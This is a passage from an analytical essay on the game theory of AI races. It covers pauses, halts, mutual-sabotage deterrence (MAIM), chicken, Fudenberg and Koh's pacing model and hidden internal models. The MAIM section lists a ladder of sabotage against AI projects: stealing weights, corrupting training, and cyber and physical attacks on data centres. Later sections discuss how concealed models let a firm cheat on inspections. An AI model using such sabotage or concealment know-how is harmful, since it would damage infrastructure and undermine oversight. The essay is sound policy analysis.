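In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the race with language models as players. Over the first five rounds of two-player races, the models chose Unsafe between 17 percent (GPT-5-nano) and 83 percent (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) of the time. The rate was 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 56 percent for people. Behaviour varied a great deal among people but stayed within a narrow range for most models.

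Position had no consistent effect on the models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when strictly last, which fits the idea that laggards are desperate. When Pham and colleagues told it to play an executive with a large appetite for risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time as a leader and 50 percent in last place. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time whatever its position, unless it had instructions about risk.

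Pham and colleagues suggest that selection explains the reversal. Unsafe choices move a player forward, so the players in front tend to be those who take risks, regardless of how being in front affects them. The same problem affects the human data and may explain why the estimates for position change sign there. An experimenter could avoid it by assigning leads at random.

Some of the models may also not have understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among those compared with people. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of play only 22 percent of the time. The results for language models are therefore weak evidence of whether states or firms that fall behind will race. People's responses to a rival's last move are better evidence, and they suggest that a visible pause by one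 side makes the other more likely to be careful.

### Can a laggard gain by stopping first?

There is an argument that the laggard should pause first, although discussion of pauses usually assumes that the leader should. A laggard that is unlikely to win would rather lose to a rival whose system is under control. If the laggard stops, the leader no longer has to hurry and can use its lead to work on safety. Both are then better off, even though the laggard has given up its small chance of winning.

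The Leuven model contains an example of this. At a cost of 0.5, both states race and the laggard gets 0.15. If the laggard stops first, publicly and in a way it cannot easily reverse, the leader gets 0.73 by pausing and 0.66 by racing, so it pauses. The laggard then gets 0.27, because its chance of winning is still 27 percent and the 15 percent risk of disaster is gone. If the leader stopped first instead, the laggard would keep racing and the leader would be worse off than before.

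If the laggard stops and the leader races on, the laggard's payoff drops to 0.08, so stopping first is worthwhile as long as the leader is more than 38 percent likely to follow. To stop too, the leader needs to be only 19 percent confident that the laggard has really stopped, because its lead protects it if the laggard has not.

But a laggard gains by stopping first only when the danger is great enough for the leader to want a mutual pause and too small for the leader to pause alone. At a cost of 1, the leader pauses anyway, and a laggard that also stopped would reduce its own payoff from 0.31 to 0.27.

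The laggard also has an incentive to break the agreement. Once the leader has paused, the laggard would get a payoff of 0.34 by starting again, rather than 0.27 by keeping its word. A promise is therefore not enough, and the laggard might have to sell its computers or let the leader inspect them. A state that distrusts its rival will hesitate to do either.

A laggard may have other reasons to refuse to stop. It may not believe that it is behind, or it may expect a sudden advance to put it in front. It may think the leader's victory would be as bad as a disaster, so making the leader safer would give it no reason to stop. If powerful AI spreads gradually and helps defenders more than attackers, a second-best system could be well worth having, and a laggard that stopped would give it up. A laggard that sees no hope of winning might also try to sabotage the leader's project instead of conceding.

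The most serious objection is that the model assumes a pause removes all of the danger, when that depends on what the leader does with the time. If making superintelligence safe takes decades and the leader can spare only a few months, the laggard gives up its chance to catch up and the risk hardly changes. The argument is strongest when the laggard trusts both the leader's intentions and its ability to solve the technical problem.

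### From a paused race to systems that are switched off

In the Leuven model's "mutual pause", both states take every precaution but one of them still wins, so it is not really a moratorium. The leader gives up nothing by agreeing to it, because its chance of winning is 73 percent, the same as in a mutual race. *The Selfish Moratorium*, the KU Leuven Chair Ethics and AI's essay on the paper, claims only that a moratorium is not necessarily against a state's interest, and accepts that the major powers still seem to think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs.

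Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, and point to open letters by researchers, opinion polls, and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. But C is a ratio, so it may not rise if governments become both more afraid of losing control and more convinced that superintelligence would bring dominance.

Switching off systems in use changes the model in two ways. First, an operator that halts alone is certain to lose, because it cannot win while its system is off. Second, the effect of a mutual halt on the lead depends on how long the halt lasts. After a short halt the leader is still ahead, because both operators turn the same systems back on, but during an indefinite halt the lead is worth nothing.

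Suppose C is 4 in the same example. Measured from an even position, which is worth 0.5 (halfway between winning and losing), disaster is then nine times as bad as losing, as in the first section. Either operator gets 0.85 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25 from running alone and −0.60 from halting alone. When both run, the leader gets 0.02 and the laggard −0.37. Both operators are in an assurance game, but how much trust each needs depends on what happens to the lead.

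| A mutual halt | Worth to leader | Worth to laggard | Trust leader needs | Trust laggard needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| preserves the lead | 0.73 | 0.27 | 56% | 92% |
| removes the lead | 0.50 | 0.50 | 71% | 48% |

In the Leuven model, a halt preserves the lead, so the laggard is harder to persuade. If a halt removed the lead, the leader would be harder to persuade, because it would exchange a probable victory for an even position. The leader may also have more users who depend on its system. Even a dependence cost of 0.1 raises the trust the leader needs for an indefinite halt from 71 to 83 percent.

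A policy like Anthropic's is therefore a better guide to how a leader will treat a delay than an indefinite shutdown. A firm with a significant lead loses relatively little by holding back its next model for some months. It has much more to lose from an agreement to switch off the systems that give it that lead, and the laggard may be the one that asks for such an agreement.

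## Mutual sabotage threats and the game of chicken

An operator that cannot persuade its rival to halt may try to force it to. Katzke and Futerman gave the danger of a Chinese attack as one reason for the United States not to start a superintelligence project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a policy on that danger. They argue that a state which bids for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project, and that this expectation will deter it. They call the arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, in which neither side dares to strike because the other could still strike back.

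### The ladder of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as a ladder, from mildest to most severe. On the lowest rung, spies read an AI developer's messages and break into its employees' phones. The next rung is covert sabotage, such as stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), corrupting its training or making its chips fail more often. The developer may never learn why the result is disappointing. Open cyberattacks follow, which can delete code or hack a data centre's cooling and power. Physical attacks on data centres and power stations come next, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these would probably be unnecessary. The top rung is large-scale attacks and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

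Rivals would have a motive to attack whether or not they expected the project to stay under control, and the project would be hard to protect. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could still recruit insiders or strike during construction. A government that understood this would expect to lose the project after spending heavily on it.

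Hendrycks and colleagues believe this standoff already exists but has to be maintained. In 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty limiting missile defences so that both would remain vulnerable, and AI powers could similarly agree not to fortify their data centres. They should also tell each other which actions would provoke which attacks, build data centres far from cities, and admit inspectors so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium, because armies want the capabilities it would forbid and some states would break any treaty not backed by a threat of force. They therefore recommend enforcement, as one would for a prisoner's dilemma, with the rivals themselves as the enforcers.

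### When the decision to halt is chicken

Threats matter most when each side wants the other to be the one that stops. The example in the first section becomes a game of chicken if one system running alone has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster and two running together have a 20 percent chance, which makes one running system a tolerable risk but not two. With winning worth 1 and a disaster costing each side 9, the payoffs are T = 0.80, R = 0, S = −1.16 and P = −1.80. The risk would rise this steeply only if the operators were making each other's systems more dangerous, for example by attacking each other's computers.

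In the two equilibria where one operator gives way, the risk of disaster is only 2 percent, but the payoffs give the operators no way to decide which of them should stop. There is also a *mixed equilibrium*, in which each operator halts with just the probability q that makes its rival indifferent between running and halting. Running gains 0.80 against a rival that halts and loses 0.64 against one that runs, so

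0.80q = 0.64(1 − q), which gives q = 0.64/1.44, or 44 percent.

Both operators then run 31 percent of the time, exactly one runs 49 percent of the time, and both halt 20 percent of the time. The probability of disaster is 0.31 × 20% + 0.49 × 2%, or about 7 percent. Each side's expected loss is 0.64, whereas neither would lose anything if both halted. The same odds can describe two rivals that don't choose at random but don't know which of them will back down.

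Safety improvements can backfire in this equilibrium. If better safeguards cut the risk of disaster when both systems run from 20 to 15 percent, each operator halts only 19 percent of the time, and the overall probability of disaster rises to about 10 percent. Real operators may not adjust this precisely. But in a game of chicken, operators halt only because they fear disaster, so reducing the risk gives them less reason to halt.

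### Commitment and chance

An operator in chicken gains by convincing its rival that it will not stop. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined a driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. An AI operator could make a similar commitment by signing contracts that guarantee uninterrupted service, or by encouraging hospitals and banks to depend on its system. In this example, a dependence cost (H) above 0.64 makes halting alone worse than running alongside the rival, so the rival can no longer expect the operator to give way. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an economy may become so dependent on AI that the cost of switching it off is prohibitive, but an operator playing chicken might welcome that cost. If both operators commit themselves at the same time, however, both systems run and the risk of disaster is 20 percent.

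Without such a commitment, a threat to keep running is hard to believe, because carrying it out against a rival that also refuses to stop leaves the threatener 0.64 worse off than halting would. Brinkmanship avoids this problem by using what Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance". Suppose one operator starts its system and leaves the decision to stop to a committee that may not agree in time. The rival does better to halt if it thinks the committee is more than 56 percent likely to miss the deadline (0.80/1.44). The threat can therefore work without being certain, though the operator that makes it must accept the same risk.

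The side with more to lose from a disaster will usually yield first. If one operator would lose 15 instead of 9 in a disaster, it should halt once it thinks its rival is more than 28 percent likely to keep running. If each operator thinks the other is 40 percent likely to keep running, the more vulnerable one halts and the other continues. If an operator would lose less than about 5.4 in a disaster, running is its dominant strategy, and a rival that knows this has to give way. An operator in chicken therefore benefits from a reputation for recklessness. This also creates a problem for anyone who tries to warn governments about AI, because if only one government believes the warning, it may become the one that yields.

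### How large a penalty removes the temptation

A credible threat of sabotage can end this contest. Suppose that a halted operator will attack a rival that runs alone, and that the attack lowers the lone runner's payoff T from 0.80 to 0.80 − x on average. Once x exceeds 0.80, running alone is worse than a mutual halt. In the chicken example, halting is already the better reply to a rival that runs, so halting becomes dominant for both sides and the game becomes harmony.

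A successful attack deprives the runner of the 0.80 it would have gained and does further damage, L. If the attack succeeds with probability s, the expected penalty is s(0.80 + L). To remove the temptation, L must exceed 0.20 if the chance of success is 80 percent, 0.80 if it is 50 percent, and 3.20 if it is 20 percent. An attack that only switches the system off has an L of zero, so it cannot remove the temptation unless it is certain to succeed.

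Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised this objection, observing that a state loses essentially the same thing, its programme, whether it halts or is attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that threats are useful even against a state determined to race. Rivals can aim their threats at the riskiest methods and push the state towards safer ones. The state must also spend money on defences that it could have spent on research, and it reveals its intentions if it fortifies its projects and refuses to negotiate. This is a reasonable argument that threats can slow or steer a race, but it does not show that they would produce a halt. Physical attacks have a larger L because they destroy chips and buildings that a halted operator would keep, but they are also more likely to start a war.

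The result also depends on whether the attacks hit an operator running its system alone or two operators both running theirs. The next table starts from the first section's prisoner's dilemma, in which two systems together have a 5 percent risk of disaster, and keeps R at 0 and S at −1.16.

| Penalty for running alone | Penalty when both run | T | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.45 | prisoner's dilemma |
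| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | −1.45 | chicken |
| 1 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.45 | assurance game |
| 1 | 1 | −0.20 | −1.45 | harmony |

If rivals attack each other only when both are racing, they turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken and then have to settle which of them halts. If they attack only a rival that races alone, they still need to trust each other before they halt. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) produces a halt without trust only if the penalty for racing is large enough whether or not the other side also races.

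### When sabotage is itself the equilibrium

In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models sabotage as an action that the United States and China take, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will be enough. In the one-shot version of the game, which Root calls a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

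This is a serious problem for deterrence, because a penalty discourages running only if a state can avoid it by halting. If the rival will sabotage the state anyway, the damage is subtracted from R and S as well as T and P, and the temptation to run is still 0.80. Every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium, so the claim in a forum post, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, that MAIM does not settle into one cannot be quite right. However, the equilibrium may be the one in which everybody attacks.

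Root then adds the "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI might bring, repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because Oye and Abraham and colleagues found that it can sustain cooperation. A model in RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* may help reconcile these results. In it, states can sustain restraint by detecting and punishing cheats, but punishment becomes a weaker deterrent as they come to believe that AGI is near, because little time remains to punish anyone.

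Root finds that cooperation may become possible once the model includes risks that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse and loss of control. Similarly, in the RAND model of restraint, a state that expects to suffer from a catastrophe it might cause has some reason to hold back, but only detection can deter a state that only wants to reach AGI first.

### Whether the threat would work

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that MAIM lacks most of the features that made nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which may seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond.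 Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies the underlying assumption that AI progress will reach some level that outsiders can detect and stop in time to prevent AI from surpassing people.

Attacks may also fail. Wildeford and Delaney note that a developer could hide its project, spread training across many sites or rebuild after an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's data centres are too big and too hot to hide easily, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that protecting everything would slow a developer down. Their reply is stronger for the near future than for later.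 If developers adapt and the chance of a successful attack falls from 50 to 20 percent, the further damage needed to deter them quadruples.

Wildeford and Delaney also expect attacks to be hard to attribute. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, this does not matter, because the fear of losing a project deters its owner whoever the attacker is. Secrecy also protects the attacker from retaliation, but it makes the attack less useful as a warning. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note that training is unpredictable enough to hide sabotage. A developer that blames a failed training run on a software fault learns nothing about its rival's resolve and has good reason to try again.

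Fear of retaliation may make a threat of sabotage hard to believe. In the chicken example, a halted operator that successfully disables its rival's system raises its payoff from −1.16 to 0. If the attack has an even chance of success, it gains 0.58 on average. If retaliation could lead to a war as bad as an AI disaster, a loss of 9, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of war is below about 6 percent. Wildeford and Delaney recall that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer risking American domination to attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar statements by American generals as evidence that a threat can work without a precise red line. If those statements deter cyberattacks, they also deter the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

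Mazarr adds that the threat could speed up the race, because a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes may be able to block the attack. He and two RAND colleagues warned that each side would watch the other almost paranoically, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come with any race to superintelligence, and that inspections and agreed escalation ladders would reduce them. They are right that a state afraid of losing would hurry anyway, but expecting an attack on its data centres gives it another reason to finish early. The proposed inspections also require cooperation from a rival that is threatening to attack.

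### A state that would rather risk disaster than lose

An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which governments know that AGI is unsafe but fear a rival's victory more. Tan's *The Suicide Region* formally models this idea as a race to act first. Standard investment theory predicts that people will wait when a project is very uncertain, and Tan tries to explain why the United States and China are accelerating instead. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind, and they recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red."

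In the chicken example, losing to the rival lowers an operator's payoff by 1. If losing lowers it by more than about 1.65, the operator would rather run alongside its rival than halt alone, so it never yields. If losing is as bad as a disaster, S, the payoff from halting alone, falls to −9, and only a penalty above 7.2 would make the operator halt while its rival is running.

But the same fear makes this operator's own threats more believable. If it attacks a lone runner and has an even chance of success, it gains 4.5 on average, so it would accept up to a 50 percent chance of a war that costs 9. A state that strongly fears losing may therefore be willing to carry out sabotage but not to give in to it, and two such states could end up fighting without either halting.

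### Resilience in place of threats

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one side could seize control. He recommends better intelligence, dispersed and protected data centres, and a society prepared to withstand attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, along with ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. This is nearly the opposite of the advice from Hendrycks and colleagues to leave data centres exposed.

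In the mixed equilibrium, resilience encourages halting if it reduces the loss from defeat, but it may encourage both operators to keep running if it reduces the damage from a disaster. If the loss from defeat is halved, each operator halts 59 percent of the time, and the chance of disaster falls from 7 to about 4 percent. If preparation instead cuts the damage from a disaster by a third, each operator halts only 10 percent of the time, the chance of disaster rises to about 16 percent, and the average damage to each side increases from 0.64 to 0.99.

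### Sabotaging a system that people already use

Hendrycks and colleagues describe threats to sabotage AI development, and sabotage would be a clumsier way to stop a finished system. Corrupting a training run can't stop a model that has already been trained, and the operator can run copies of it elsewhere. An attacker might have to shut down whole data centres, including those that serve hospitals and banks, which would be hard to conceal and would hurt civilians.

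Dependence on the system also makes the threat less effective. Users bear the dependence cost H whether an attack takes the system away or the operator halts it voluntarily. Running the system gives the operator a chance of avoiding that cost, since the attack may fail. If H is 0.40 and the attack has an even chance of success, the further damage has to exceed 1.20 to deter the operator from running, compared with 0.80 when nobody depends on the system.

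Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention joint off-switches, which might work better than sabotage for a system already in use. If each side could reliably switch off the other's system, neither could gain by keeping only its own running, and the threat would work with almost no further damage.

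## Pausing as an equilibrium: Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing

A firm can respond to a rival that speeds up by speeding up too, rather than by attacking the rival's data centres. If both would lose from the resulting race, the prospect of it may keep both slow. The economists Fudenberg and Koh published a model of this idea in September 2026, shortly after Dario Amodei called on AI firms to slow down until safety research and institutions caught up. They ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

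### Speed, safety and profit

In the model, each of two firms chooses a development speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety, which represents the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, advances at a constant speed g between zero and one, whatever the firms do.

No disaster can occur while the more capable firm is level with safety or behind it. Once that firm is ahead, a disaster may occur at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The less capable firm does not add to the risk. Two firms are *pacing* when they advance together at speed g, exactly level with safety. Pacing is milder than a pause because development continues.

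A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's capability at a rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance equally. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2 and β is 1, so an extra 0.01 of capability raises a firm's profit by about 2 percent and lowers its rival's by about 1 percent. Safety advances at half the maximum speed (g = 0.5), and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3 per unit of time.

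The chance of disaster per unit of time, or *hazard*, may rise as the leader pulls further ahead of safety, so a race can become more dangerous as it goes on. Fudenberg and Koh summarize this with the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make an endless race, starting level with safety, worth as much to the firms as the race they face. In the example it is 0.9.

### Three regions

Profits grow at the rate α − β when both firms race and at g(α − β) when both pace. Pacing therefore lowers the growth rate by (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 in the example, but removes the danger. Both firms are better off pacing if the effective hazard is above 0.5.

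A leader that slows while its rival keeps racing gives up more, because the rival's progress still reduces its profits. It loses (1 − g)α in growth, or 1 in the example, so slowing alone is worthwhile only if the effective hazard is above 1.

According to the main theorem, these two amounts separate three regions. "Stable" here means that neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour, whatever the starting position, when each firm's strategy depends only on the two capabilities and the state of safety.

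- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing by both firms is not.

The middle region is (1 − g)β wide, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. At an effective hazard of 0.9, the example is in this region. Joint pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 to each firm, measured in units of time at its starting profit, and joint racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345. Both firms would do better if both paced, but they may still end up racing.

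### Which game the firms are playing

To compare the regions with the four standard games, suppose two equally capable firms start level with safety and must choose speeds they can't later change. T is the payoff for racing against a rival that paces, and S the payoff for pacing against a rival that races. The table uses the example's numbers with a constant hazard.

| Hazard | T | R | P | S | Game if speeds are fixed | Stable if firms can respond |
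|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.556 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.303 | deadlock | racing |
| 0.9 | 0.417 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.256 | prisoner's dilemma | racing and pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.286 | 0.222 | assurance game | pacing |

At a hazard of 0.3, both firms earn more from the race than from pacing, so they have no reason to want an agreement.

At 0.9, the fixed-speed game is a prisoner's dilemma, since a firm would get 0.417 by racing while its rival kept pacing. But in the full model, the rival sees the acceleration at once and starts racing too. The firm that accelerated then gets 0.345, less than the 0.400 it got while both were pacing. Because firms can respond to each other, the full model is something like an assurance game, in which each firm will pace if it expects the other to.

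At 1.5, the model resembles the standard games less closely. With fixed speeds the firms are in an assurance game, so two equally capable firms could still be stuck in a race. Neither could reduce the danger by slowing down, because the other would still be ahead of safety. Racing is unstable in the full model only because a firm already in front gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. That gain doesn't make slowing the best choice for a firm that is level or behind, so the full model isn't a harmony game either.

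### The threat of a renewed race

Fudenberg and Koh also show that the threat of a race can sustain pacing under a much wider range of profit functions. Both firms follow a grim trigger, racing forever once either of them departs from pacing. As long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this strategy sustains pacing exactly when each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing. Under that limit on the hazard, racing is the best reply to a rival that races, so a firm that has been cheated will want to carry out its threat. Because the condition must hold for both firms, a single firm that expects to do better in a race can prevent pacing.

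In RAND's repeated game, cheating could succeed if AGI arrived before the other side had responded. Fudenberg and Koh's model rules this out, because neither firm ever wins outright and each can always respond to the other. If Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of a few months could be decisive, the threat of a renewed race will deter cheating much less than the model implies.

Cooperation between profit-seeking firms may also be dangerous. If the firms are patient enough (in the example, a discount rate below 1.5 at most), they can take turns, one racing while the other waits, and both earn more than they would from pacing. Each profits so much from its time in front that both accept a risk of disaster that pacing would have avoided.

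### When one firm is ahead

Suppose the leader is level with safety and 0.1 ahead of its rival, again at an effective hazard of 0.9. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, while the leader advances only as fast as safety. They are level after 0.2 units of time, and both pace from then on. The follower's racing is part of the cooperative equilibrium, though an outsider who saw one firm slow down while the other went at full speed might think that cooperation had failed.

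If the leader waits for the follower to catch up and both then pace, the leader's payoff is 0.370. If the follower keeps racing once it has caught up, the leader has to race again too and ends up with 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing from the start. So the leader needs to be only about 17 percent sure that its rival will pace once they are level. It loses little by trying because it faces no danger while it waits and can return to racing at any time.

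A bigger lead makes this leader less willing to slow down. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead prefers to race for ever, because its rival would take too long to catch up and would win too much of its business in the meantime. In the Leuven model, a lead has the opposite effect, because the leader keeps its advantage when both sides pause. If the hazard is above 1, Fudenberg and Koh's leader will slow down however far ahead it is, provided it is still level with safety. A leader beyond safety may first race a little further to extend its lead, and then pause until safety or its rival catches up.

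*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI development, argues that a company which pauses alone may sacrifice years of work and its place among the leaders without making the world safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this is true of a follower or a firm exactly level with its rival. A leader that slows down makes the world safer, but only until the follower overtakes it. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a more hopeful model, in which, when one company credibly commits to slower development, its competitors slow down too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower slows down only after it has caught up.

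### Faster safety research and more patient firms

Faster safety research makes pacing less of a sacrifice. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the upper one from 1 to 0.4. At a constant hazard of 0.9, both pacing and racing are stable when g is 0.5, but only pacing is stable when g is 0.8. If g falls to 0.05, the lower cutoff rises to 0.95, so only racing is stable at that hazard.

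But safety research can also make racing less dangerous, because the firms pull away from safety more slowly. If the hazard rises in proportion to the leader's distance from safety, this effect can keep mutual racing stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. In the example, this happens if the hazard rises by less than 4 for each unit of distance. A government that funds safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but may still have to persuade the firms to expect it of each other.

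Patience matters when a race becomes more dangerous over time, because a patient firm gives more weight to later dangers. In the example, the hazard rises by about 6.4 for each unit of distance, and the effective hazard of 0.9 assumes a discount rate of 3. With the same dangers, a discount rate of 2 gives an effective hazard of 1.12, and only pacing is stable, while a rate of 8 gives 0.41, and only racing is stable. A firm that must satisfy its investors soon may therefore race where a better-funded one would pace. *Who Can Say No?* argues that the AI companies' investors have bet on speed and will not let them slow down.

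### Models that rivals cannot see

All of this assumes that each firm can see how capable the other is, but laboratories often use their most capable models internally before anyone outside knows about them. On 5 November 2026, the research organisation METR published an investigation of Anthropic's internal work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the investigation described three unreleased models, the first of which had finished training in July. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the public models alone could have suggested that the rate of progress had not changed. A rival that watched only Anthropic's releases might therefore have missed the acceleration.

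In a second version of their model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new capability remains hidden for a fixed lag L, after which the firm deploys it and its rival sees it. A firm that secretly starts racing can build up a lead for L units of time before its rival responds. With the example's numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, cheating is worth

0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L).

With no lag, this value is 0.345, the same as in a joint race. As the lag L grows, it approaches 0.417, the value of racing against a rival that never responds. It reaches 0.40, the value of pacing, when L is about 0.61. With that lag, the cheat gains a lead of 0.30 and earns about 36 percent more than it would in a race between equals, and it keeps this advantage until a disaster occurs.

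| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | any lag |

When the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile, the firms can sustain it only if they see each other's progress almost immediately. At a hazard of 1 or more, secrecy does not prevent pacing, because a firm would not want to race even if its rival never found out.

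The length of these lags in months depends on how long one unit of time is. If a discount rate of 3 per unit represented 30 percent a year, one unit would be ten years and a lag of 0.61 would be about six years. But profits in a joint race would then grow by only 10 percent a year, far more slowly than the revenues of the leading AI firms have grown. A shorter unit fits fast-growing firms better and makes the permissible lag shorter.

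Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the laboratories could reduce the lag. Anthropic has promised such evaluators as part of its commitment to pacing. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR's investigation was separate from that promise but shows why evaluators are useful. He also says Anthropic redacted much of the report, partly because details of what was driving the acceleration might help others go faster.

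In the model, a rival needs to know only how capable a firm's systems are, so an evaluator could publish test scores and keep the methods secret. *Who Can Say No?* recommends that laboratories disclose who makes which decisions, but this would not shorten the lag because it doesn't reveal what their models can do. Both firms also have to be open. If evaluators monitor Anthropic but not its rival, the rival can still gain as much as before by racing in secret.

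The lag calculation assumes that a hidden model creates neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it. OpenAI's summer break-in involved models under test, so hidden models can be dangerous before deployment. A firm that raced in secret would face that danger sooner, which makes cheating less attractive. On the other hand, METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. If hidden models speed up research, a cheating firm could build a larger lead before anyone noticed.

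### From pacing to switching off

Some of the model's assumptions matter as much for a halt as for a pause. Both firms know the hazard and the current level of safety. If one firm estimated the hazard at 0.4 and the other at 0.9, the first would value a joint race at 0.417 and refuse to pace. The model also has only two firms, and a third that kept racing could take the frontier past safety on its own. Finally, a disaster costs each firm only its future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

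In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, firms can restart development whenever they like, so a leader can risk slowing down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that cannot restart, so each may wait for the other to stop first.

The biggest difference from a halt is that the firms cannot withdraw a capability they already have. If their systems are already beyond safety, pausing leaves them running, and the danger continues until safety catches up. Suppose two equally capable firms are ahead of safety and face a constant hazard of 0.9. Pausing until safety catches up, and pacing from then on, is better than racing only if the wait is shorter than about 0.12 units of time, which means the firms must be less than about 0.06 ahead of safety. A higher hazard would make them willing to wait longer, but never more than about a third of a unit, because a very high hazard would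 probably destroy their profits before safety caught up.

Switching off could help here. If both firms withdrew only the capability that lay beyond safety, they would end the danger at once but lose some profit. This would be better than racing as long as they were less than about 0.15 ahead of safety, more than twice the distance at which pausing works. A dependence cost of 0.03 would cut that distance to 0.065 and remove almost all of the advantage over pausing.

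A halt is also easier to break, because a firm can restart its system at once. Restarting a system that was 0.15 beyond safety would immediately give the firm a lead that would take 0.3 units of time to build by racing against a rival that paced.

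## Waiting for the rival to stop first: the war of attrition

Two firms that cannot restart after stopping may each wait for the other to stop first. Game theorists call this a *war of attrition*. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the model in 1974 to study conflicts between animals, and economists have since applied it to price wars and bargaining.

Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, analyse a general two-player version. Each player chooses when to concede if the other has not already done so. Conceding is worth less the longer a player waits, but at any moment a player does better if the other concedes first. Applied to AI, this is chicken played out over time, with each operator keeping a dangerous system running in the hope that the other will switch off first.

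Sometimes one player concedes immediately because it expects the other to hold out. Both may also hold out until a fixed end date, if reaching that date together is better than conceding at the start. But according to Hendricks and colleagues, economists have mostly studied equilibria in which both players concede at random times. A player will concede at random only if conceding now is as good as conceding a moment later. Its rival must therefore concede at a rate equal to the loss from waiting divided by the gain from conceding second.

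### An illustration with a shared risk

We can apply this rule to two operators whose systems threaten them both. The illustration assumes that:

- while both systems run, a disaster arrives at a constant rate λ and leaves each side D worse off than stopping first would;
- the first stop is permanent, and ends both the contest and the danger;
- the side that would have stopped second ends up v better off than the side that stopped first;
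- both sides know D and v, which are the same for each, and running brings no other costs or income.

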